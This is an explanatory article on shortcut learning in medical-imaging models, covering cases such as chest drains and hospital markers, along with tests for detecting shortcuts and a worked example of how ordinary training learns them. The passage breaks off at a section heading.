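# Spurious correlations in pretrained medical-imaging models and invariant risk minimisation as a remedy

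## What are spurious correlations, shortcuts and pretrained representations?

A medical-imaging model is a neural network that takes in a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs the probability that the patient has a given disease. It learns from past images that each come with a diagnosis, called the label. Those images also show things other than disease, such as tubes, wires, letters that a radiographer placed at the edge, the grain of a particular scanner, and the patient's age and build. Some of these occur alongside the diagnosis in the training data without being signs of the disease. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate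 Layer Knowledge Distillation*, note that popular chest X-ray datasets often contain images taken after treatment, with the drain visible. A drain is therefore a good predictor of pneumothorax in such data, but it can't help identify the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between an image feature and a label that should not be expected to hold in other settings. This definition follows *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), and it means that whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the model will be used. On a ward where every patient is scanned after treatment, a chest drain would still predict pneumothorax, although the prediction would give doctors no new information. A *shortcut* is a spuriously correlated feature that a model actually uses for its predictions. Invariant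 risk minimisation (IRM), the remedy proposed in the 2019 paper, trains a model on data from several sources, seeking a representation on which the same classifier is optimal for every source.

### Encoders, heads and pretraining

An image classifier has two parts. The *encoder*, $\Phi$, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $z=\Phi(x)$, its *representation*. The *classifier head*, $w$, turns that vector into a prediction. Many heads are linear: they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and squash the sum into a probability,

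$$\hat y=\sigma(w^\top z+b).$$

The encoder is much larger than the head. In the experiments in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), the biomedical image encoder BiomedCLIP produces 512 numbers per X-ray, and the radiology encoder RAD-DINO produces 768. None of these numbers has a predefined meaning. As *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) points out, this is why nobody can simply look up whether a head relies on a particular kind of information about the patient.

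Before the diagnostic task comes *pretraining*, in which developers train the encoder on a large image collection for another goal, such as matching X-rays to their written reports. An encoder that others then reuse for many tasks is a *foundation model*. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, add that size alone does not make a model a foundation model, and that ordinary use of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, does not automatically count as using one.

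A hospital that wants a pneumothorax detector can train the pretrained encoder further along with a new head, which is called *fine-tuning*, or it can keep the encoder's weights fixed and train only the head, which is called using a *frozen encoder*. Other options update some of the encoder's weights. Phuntsho and colleagues' review found no consistent ranking among these approaches in controlled comparisons. The choice matters for shortcuts because, with a frozen encoder, training can change how the head uses the representation but not what the representation contains. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, see no reason why a head would not use a feature that it can identify and that correlates with the label.

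### Training and testing

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): choose the encoder and the head so that the average error over the pooled training images is as small as possible. With $n$ images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$,

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so one confident mistake adds about as much to the total loss as twenty confident correct predictions. If the encoder is frozen, the minimisation is over $w$ alone.

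An *environment*, $e$, is a set of data from one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one scanner. The risk of a model $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there, $R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)]$. When hospitals A and B contribute equally many images, ERM minimises $\tfrac12R^A+\tfrac12R^B$ (up to sampling noise), and nothing in the sum records which image came from where. Arjovsky and colleagues object to precisely this. Their illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows, where green pasture lies behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another. The difference between 80 and 90 is a clue that pasture is no part of a cow, and pooling throws the clue away. What one would like to keep small is the risk in the worst environment that the model might ever meet,

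$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}}R^e(f),$$

but $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes hospitals that nobody has collected data from. The practical stand-in is an *out-of-distribution test*, on data from conditions absent from training.

The more common test holds out a random share of the same dataset. It cannot expose a shortcut, because the spurious correlation is just as strong in the held-out share. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the layout changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent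 external validation in only 173 of the 705 studies of adapted medical foundation models they reviewed. Even an external test can miss a shortcut if the same spurious correlation happens to hold at the new hospital.

The usual metric is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance is 0.5, but a model can score lower. Kina and Petersen sort their test images into *aligned cases*, where the shortcut points to the correct label (pneumothorax with a drain, no pneumothorax without one), and *misaligned cases*, where it points to the wrong one. A model that relied only on the drain would have an AUROC of 1 on the aligned cases and 0 on the misaligned ones.

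*Prevalence* is the share of patients in a dataset who have the disease, and it varies widely. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report pneumothorax in 3.1% of their training images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 10.4% of the same collection's official test set, and 0.4% of PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante. On PadChest, a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be right 99.6% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5, which is one reason the field prefers AUROC to accuracy.

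AUROC also has a limitation, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases and not on the threshold at which a doctor would act. Glocker and colleagues tested a "no finding" detector on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and set a single threshold so that 20% of scans with a finding were wrongly labelled "no finding". Among Black patients the error rate was 23%, although AUROC was slightly higher for them than for White patients (0.88 against 0.87).

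### Correlated, decodable, used

Three claims about a feature such as a drain each need their own evidence: that it correlates with the disease, that it can be decoded from the representation, and that the model uses it. Discussions of shortcuts often conflate these claims.

Counting images shows whether a feature and a disease are *correlated* in a dataset, provided that both have been labelled. In the NIH test set, Pedersen and colleagues report that 13.9% of the images with a drain have a pneumothorax label, against 7.3% of those without, an odds ratio of about 2. These counts depend on the accuracy of the labels. For images without pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another classifier, and in three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, they could see a drain although the image was labelled as having none. Counts within a single dataset cannot show whether the correlation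 is also *spurious*. That takes either a second dataset in which the link differs or knowledge of how the link arises (the drain is inserted because of the diagnosis). Even then, some features are hard to classify. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) stresses that age may be partly a cause of the disease, in which case a model is partly right to rely on it.

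A feature is *decodable* from a representation $z$ if a simple classifier can recover it from $z$. The standard evidence is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output to predict the feature instead of the disease, and scored on patients it has not seen. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) applies such probes to RAD-DINO for sex, age, weight and body mass index, none of which radiology reports routinely include. If a linear probe fails, a non-linear classifier may still be able to recover the feature. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted from their representations everything that was linearly predictable from a patient's sex, and a small non-linear network still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.97.

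*Used* describes the whole model, encoder and head together. A successful probe is only weak evidence of use, as Glocker and colleagues show with an example of coloured shapes. In their example, a representation has two numbers, and colour depends on their sum and shape on their difference. A head that classifies colour takes the sum. A probe for shape, trained on the same two numbers, takes the difference and succeeds completely, although shape plays no part in the colour decision. A positive probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence of use. Researchers on language models had reached the same view earlier. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that properties a probe reads easily often have little to do with the model's main task.

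To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers have to change its inputs and see how its predictions change. They can edit the image, as *RadEdit* (2023) does with a generative model, or test on misaligned cases, where the shortcut and the label disagree, such as a pneumothorax without a drain. The misaligned test is easy to run but doesn't fully isolate the shortcut, since a pneumothorax without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see.

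Kim and colleagues intervened on the representations of 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, using six frozen encoders. For each of 24 patient attributes, they removed the attribute's linear trace, retrained the head to detect each of ten findings, and recorded how much AUROC fell. Sex was the most decodable attribute (AUROC 0.942), but removing it lowered detection AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which was less decodable (0.774), caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the correlation between attribute and finding accounted for about half of the variance in these drops. Removing an attribute may also remove signs of disease, which is why Kim and colleagues call their measure associational. Because they retrained the head each time, the near-zero drop for sex shows that a head can perform nearly as well without its linear trace, but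 the original head may still have used it.

Brown and colleagues intervened during training, turning up or down how strongly a model encodes age while it learns to detect fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). In two sets of these models, a probe could predict age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Where the training data had no age difference between patients with and without effusion, the models' performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age. Where Brown and colleagues had built in a gap of 11 years, it differed by 47% per decade. How well the probe could predict age therefore cannot explain the difference.

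### What can change between hospitals

A shortcut does harm when conditions change, and the kind of change matters. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify these changes by cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease $Y$ affects the patient's body $Z$, and the scanner produces an image $X$ of the body. Any step in that chain can differ between hospitals.

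A change in image appearance, which Castro and colleagues call acquisition shift, alters $P(X\mid Z)$, so the same chest looks different on another machine. *RadEdit* lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and image markings among the features affected. Prevalence shift alters $P(Y)$. For example, pleural effusion appears in 41% of the CheXpert scans that Glocker and colleagues used and in 25% of those from MIMIC-CXR. A model trained on CheXpert and applied to MIMIC-CXR may rank patients just as well but give probabilities that are too high. If the new prevalence is known, reweighting the training cases corrects for the shift.

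The third possibility is a change in the link between a feature and the disease, and this is the change that turns a shortcut into an error. Castro and colleagues describe a closely related problem, manifestation shift, in which the disease affects the anatomy differently, so that $P(Z\mid Y)$ changes. They hold that correcting for this requires strong assumptions. A chest drain is also an effect of the disease, though not an anatomical one, and local practice determines how often patients with the disease have one. The people who assemble a dataset can also create such a link by accident. If both the diagnosis and some feature of the image affect which cases they keep, the two become associated in the data even where neither influences the other.

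A remedy for one kind of shift may not work for another. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that handle acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. The two shifts can also occur together. If the hospital with sicker patients uses a distinctive scanner, the appearance of that scanner's images will correlate with disease in the pooled data, even though the scanner doesn't cause the disease.

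### Three invented hospitals

A small example in which only the link varies between hospitals will make the later arguments easier to check. Hospitals A and B contribute equal numbers of training images, and hospital C supplies the out-of-distribution test. Half of the patients at each hospital have a pneumothorax. This proportion is far higher than the real figures, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and holding it constant rules out prevalence shift.

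Two features can each be present or absent in an image. One is a lung sign, a visible effect of the collapse itself. At all three hospitals, it is present in 75% of patients with a pneumothorax and absent in 75% of those without, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of cases. The other is a chest drain, which agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at A and 80% at B, and these rates are also the same for patients with and without a pneumothorax. Some patients without a pneumothorax have a drain for another reason, such as fluid. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the drain occur independently. Hospital C takes its images before treatment, so no image there shows a drain.

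For 1,000 patients at each hospital, 500 with a pneumothorax and 500 without, the counts are these:

| Hospital | Sign present, pneumothorax | Sign present, no pneumothorax | Drain present, pneumothorax | Drain present, no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 375 | 125 | 450 | 50 |
| B (training) | 375 | 125 | 400 | 100 |
| C (test) | 375 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

In the training data, the drain is the better of the two predictors at both hospitals. At C, every patient with a pneumothorax is a misaligned case.

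## Which shortcuts have models learned from medical images, and how was this shown?

Researchers once rarely tested a network at a hospital that had contributed nothing to its training. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did so in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had done this for a radiology network. That study and the best-known COVID-19 study, from 2020, are now old. Both used DenseNet-121, a small network by current standards, pretrained on ImageNet. Today's foundation models may or may not share its weaknesses, but the same tests can be applied to any model.

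### The hospital as a shortcut

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

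The model did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it had trained on. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading because it made the model's performance seem to drop in Indiana.

AUROC can be higher on the combined collections than on either one alone because it compares random pairs of diseased and healthy cases, including pairs from different hospitals. Across the two collections, 91% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it come from the NIH, so about 73% of pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A program that ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all these pairs right. It gets fewer than 2% wrong and ties on the remaining 25%, which count half, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech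 and colleagues ran this program on their test images and got 0.861.

A network can easily identify which hospital an image comes from. A separate model did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that radiographers place in the corner to mark left and right were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because the model could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

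A model can therefore identify the hospital from the image. To test whether a pneumonia model would use this information, Zech and colleagues trained a model on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. The two hospitals contributed equally to every set, and the overall pneumonia rate stayed at about 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, new images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
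|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored on images from Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the sampling was designed to change only the link between hospital and disease. It is weaker evidence of how large the harm is, because Indiana had just 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

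An external test alone can't show why performance changed. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Most Mount Sinai images also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Either difference could change the AUROC of a model that used no shortcut, and Zech and colleagues note that it could rise or fall. The model trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana (0.815) than those trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), so pooling may have helped there, although with 39 cases the difference may be noise.

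The problem persists even when a model is trained and deployed at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

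In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a network on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. It did better than chance, presumably by using information correlated with drinking habits, such as the patient's sex or the clinic that took the image. A good score on a medical task likewise shows that the image contains information correlated with the label, but that information may not be medical.

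### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many research groups needed X-rays of COVID-19 patients and took them from wherever they could, adding older X-rays from another source as the healthy comparison. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset. It had 408 COVID-19 images, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Since each source supplied only one label, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. (Single-label sources also cause trouble for IRM, as a later section explains.)

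The models did very well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain's Valencian region. DeGrave and colleagues had expected training on the Spanish images to work better, because both the positive and the negative cases came from one region and one research team. When they tested models trained on those images on the original dataset, performance again dropped by a large amount. The drop apparently occurred because the positive Spanish images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period.

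DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to picking up stray features, showed the same drop. The second check addressed a mismatch in the labels. An image published in a scientific paper probably shows visible disease, whereas a Spanish patient could have a positive swab and clear lungs. The drop persisted when they counted only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks, which Zech and colleagues could not do with their data, leave a shortcut as the most likely explanation.

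To find out which features were responsible, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The X-rays therefore contained real signs of COVID-19 that the models could use, along with several shortcuts that were easier to find.

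A saliency map shows which parts of an image a model is sensitive to, but not how its output would change if those parts were different, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. They swapped the corner markers between the X-rays of a COVID-19-positive patient and a negative one. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative patient's log-odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

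Editing of this kind is the most direct evidence that a model uses a marker, since everything else in the image stays the same. However, the figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker can change the model's output enormously but not how often it determines the diagnosis. The method can also only test markers that someone already suspects.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that the half of the performance that survived in Spain may not all be real skill, because some shortcuts may hold in both places. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well in outside images as in familiar ones. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, a model can use sex to help predict the disease in both. Patient positioning, which the shoulder experiment had shown to matter, also differed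 between positive and negative images in a similar way in the two datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. That seems a fair reading, though they had no way to directly measure how much came from shortcuts shared by both datasets.

### Chest drains, tumour biomarkers and tests within subgroups

Chest drains are a likely example of a shortcut that also appears in data from other hospitals, since a model that detects drains may pass an external test at any hospital that scans patients after treatment. Zech and colleagues pointed this out in 2018.

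Stratification helps reveal shortcuts by dividing the test cases by the suspected feature and scoring each group separately. Among patients who all have a chest drain, for example, the presence of a drain can't help the model tell who has a pneumothorax. According to *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), two studies showed that drains affect how well models classify pneumothorax: *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) and *Detecting shortcuts in medical images* (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 2023). *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* uses "hidden stratification" for any case in which a model that is accurate on average does much worse on some subset of images, and reports that the gap can exceed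 20%. The average can hide such a gap because it mostly reflects the larger groups.

The largest recent example comes from pathology, where some models use microscope images of tumour tissue to predict biomarkers, molecular properties of the tumour that help doctors choose a treatment and normally need a laboratory test. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, Dawood and colleagues analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested models within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers, according to the University of Warwick's March 2026 statement *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, which doesn't give the size of the fall.

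Its main example is the *BRAF* gene, whose mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a separate tumour biomarker. A model trained to detect the mutation can learn to recognise MSI instead, and it will be right as long as the two occur together. If the test includes only tumours with MSI, the model can no longer use MSI to tell which ones have the mutation. Unlike a metal token in the corner of an image, MSI is a biological feature visible in the tissue. It is still a shortcut for detecting *BRAF* mutations, because a patient may have one without the other and could then receive the wrong treatment.

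*Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer* fits this account. It describes a model developed on slides from 1,376 patients and validated on another 536. On outside patients, its AUROC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for mutations in the gene *RNF43* and 0.78 for *BRAF*. The biomarkers it predicted well were largely those that correlate with MSI, and a review by pathologists showed that the predictions depended considerably on the tissue patterns of MSI. In the journal version, *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, the share of tumours with MSI ranges from 7% to 35% across the patient groups, so how much this shortcut helps a model may well vary too.

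The Warwick researchers also compared the models with predictions based on tumour grade alone. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, and hospitals already record it. For certain tasks, the models were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone was about 75% accurate. This limits how much of the models' accuracy can be attributed to finding anything new, though it doesn't prove that they use grade.

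Stratification requires labels for the feature and can leave very small groups. A model can also score lower within a group because its cases are harder, as may be true of pneumothoraces without a drain. A drop within subgroups is therefore strong evidence that the overall score depended on the mix of patients, but somewhat weaker evidence about what the model does with any one image.

### Covering up the anatomy

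Masking can show that a model relies on a shortcut even if nobody has guessed what the shortcut is, unlike the methods described so far. Researchers only need to know where the disease should be visible. They cover that part of the image and check whether the model still works.

Sourget and colleagues trained and tested models on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest for five diagnoses, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. They trained separate models on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images showing only the lungs. In a stricter version, they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs to hide their outline too. Models trained and tested on these images still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every diagnosis.

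They also gave a sample of masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. He found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. His results help show whether the masks left real signs of disease uncovered, such as fluid around the lung, which may extend beyond the lung's outline. If enough signs had remained to explain the models' scores, an experienced reader would probably have found more than two cases, although 35 is a small sample and the resident also struggled with some full images.

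A masked image still contains some information about the patient. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and its AUROC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The models given images with the lungs masked did better, so they must have used other information in the images, though not necessarily anything medical.

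Training a model on masked images can show that the borders contain usable information, but it gives little evidence about whether a model trained on full images uses that information. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested their full-image models on masked images. For all five diagnoses, these models did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left, which suggests that they relied on information outside the lungs. However, a lung cut out on a black background looks like nothing in the training data, and this may explain some of the poor performance. The models scored considerably higher when the whole rectangle around the lungs was shown, which could mean that they used structures next to the lungs or that the sharp cut had lowered their scores.

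Masking can also make a model seem more reliable than it is. The same researchers trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose it from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.58 or lower with the disc covered and 0.78 with only the disc visible, as expected if the models relied on the disc. But the size of the disc is not a sign of glaucoma, and when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area for one group of patients and not the other, the AUROC of the disc-only model could reach 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The model used the right part of the image but was very sensitive to its size, which covering or uncovering the whole disc would not reveal.

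Explanation methods can also miss shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, which hides parts of an image in turn and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. They found that a pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart, which a doctor can easily understand because patients with heart disease often have pacemakers. In other images, SHAP highlighted areas near the border where there was nothing to see. Because it divides the image into regions, it may also miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

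Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, went after these diffuse shortcuts by destroying the anatomy altogether. They shuffled the pixels of each image at random, which leaves the number of dark and bright pixels unchanged but makes the picture unreadable to any doctor. Then they trained a new model on the shuffled images. If it did better than chance, they took the excess as an estimate of how much an ordinary model gains from the way the data were acquired, and subtracted it:

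$$P_{\text{est}}=P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{shuffled}}+0.5.$$

Here $P_{\text{source}}$ is the ordinary model's AUROC on held-out data from its own source, $P_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the AUROC of the model trained on shuffled data, and $P_{\text{est}}$ is the predicted AUROC at another hospital. For one collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the ordinary model scored 0.99 and the shuffled one 0.80, giving a predicted external score of about 0.69. The actual external score was 0.64. Across 13 datasets, which also included CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and written hospital records, the average AUROC was 0.87 internally and 0.68 externally. The predicted external average was 0.64.

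Brightness can be a real sign of disease, since fluid and infection make lungs whiter. Ong Ly and colleagues partly address this objection by testing the models trained on shuffled data on shuffled data from other hospitals, where the average AUROC was 0.52. If overall brightness were a dependable sign of disease, the models should have scored higher. The subtraction is harder to defend because it assumes that an ordinary model gains exactly as much from acquisition features as the shuffled model does, although the ordinary model can also use anatomy. As a result, its errors vary between datasets. For a collection of heart tracings, the formula predicted 0.52 and the true figure was 0.70. For models trained on CheXpert, it predicted 0.72, but the external scores of 0.76 and 0.77 were closer to the uncorrected 0.79. When no external data are available, the method is probably more useful for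 warning that performance may drop elsewhere than for predicting by how much.

### Auditing the data before training

All these tests require a finished model, but researchers can also inspect the dataset first. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) looked for two features that vary with equipment and software, contrast and sharpness. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since neither group showed disease, a network could learn to separate them only by the alteration. They call the trained network a shortcut detective.

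Before using their detectives, Zhang and colleagues checked them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The detectives should not be able to tell these two groups apart, and they hardly could, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56. After Zhang and colleagues added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness, the detectives separated the groups perfectly. The first result suggests that COVID-19 itself doesn't produce the differences that the detectives respond to, assuming the Henry Ford data are free of such shortcuts.

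On COVIDx, a widely available public dataset, the detectives distinguished COVID-19 patients from others with AUROCs of 0.84 (sharpness) and 0.81 (contrast), despite having no training on the disease. On three datasets from medical institutions, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the similarly sized Henry Ford dataset. The COVIDx model had an AUROC of 1.00 internally but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside datasets. The Henry Ford model had an AUROC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside datasets. Selecting a model by internal performance would therefore have favoured the one that did much worse on outside data. The detectives' results had already indicated the problem with COVIDx, although other shortcuts in the dataset may also have contributed to the drop.

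G-AUDIT, a framework published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, is more general. It rates each attribute that a dataset records about its cases, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age, by how much it reveals about the label and how easily a network can detect it in the data. These ratings correspond to "correlated" and "decodable" in the first section. An attribute that rates highly on both is a likely shortcut, but this kind of audit can't prove that a model uses it, because no model has been trained yet. It also can't rate an attribute that nobody recorded.

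An audit also applies only to the combination of images it examined. Zhang and colleagues found no contrast or sharpness shortcut in three datasets, including BIMCV, from the Valencian region. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish COVID-19 images from the same project and found that models trained on them failed elsewhere. The results are compatible because the two studies used different negative images. Zhang and colleagues used patients from the same hospitals and months as the positive cases, while DeGrave and colleagues used PadChest, which came from one hospital and an earlier period.

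## Why does ordinary training learn a shortcut when real signs of disease are present?

If a real sign of disease and a shortcut both carry information about the label, a model that uses both will usually have a lower training loss than one that uses only the sign. Ordinary training (ERM) only minimises that loss, so it is working as specified when it learns the shortcut, even though the developers did not intend this. The example of the three invented hospitals shows how badly this can turn out.

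### The drain lowers the training loss

Let $s$ be $+1$ if the lung sign is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and let $d$ do the same for the drain. Half of the patients have a pneumothorax, so the odds are even before anyone looks at the image. Because the sign and the drain occur independently among patients with the same diagnosis, Bayes' rule allows their log-odds to be added. The sign agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of cases and contributes $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ in whichever direction it points. The drain agrees in 90% of cases at hospital A and 80% at B, or 85% of the pooled data, and contributes $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$:

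$$\ln\frac{P(\text{pneumothorax}\mid s,d)}{P(\text{no pneumothorax}\mid s,d)}=1.10\,s+1.73\,d.$$

Given enough images, ERM arrives at these weights, because no other predictions based on the two features have a lower cross-entropy.

| Lung sign | Drain | Share of training images | Predicted probability of pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 33.75% | 94% |
| Absent | Present | 16.25% | 65% |
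| Present | Absent | 16.25% | 35% |
| Absent | Absent | 33.75% | 6% |

Whenever the sign and the drain disagree, the prediction follows the drain. A model that always answered 50% would have an average loss of 0.69. Using only the sign reduces this to 0.56, only the drain to 0.42, and both to 0.35. The model with both features would also be more accurate on held-out images from A and B than the model with only the sign (85% against 75%). Training at one hospital wouldn't have avoided the problem, because the drain's weight would be 2.20 at A and 1.39 at B, both above the sign's 1.10.

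At hospital C no image shows a drain, so every prediction includes the $-1.73$. The model gives patients with the lung sign a 35% probability of pneumothorax and those without it 6%. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies every patient as healthy, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, is zero. Its average loss is 0.83, which is worse than predicting 50% for every patient. A model that used only the sign would detect 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax.

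Much of this failure would not show up in the AUROC, which falls from 0.91 on the pooled training hospitals to 0.75 at C, the same as the sign alone achieves at every hospital. Since no patient at C has a drain, only the sign affects the ranking. Lowering the threshold to 20% would restore the sensitivity to 75%, but the staff at C would first have to notice the problem, probably by checking the model on their own labelled images.

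### Some features are easier to learn

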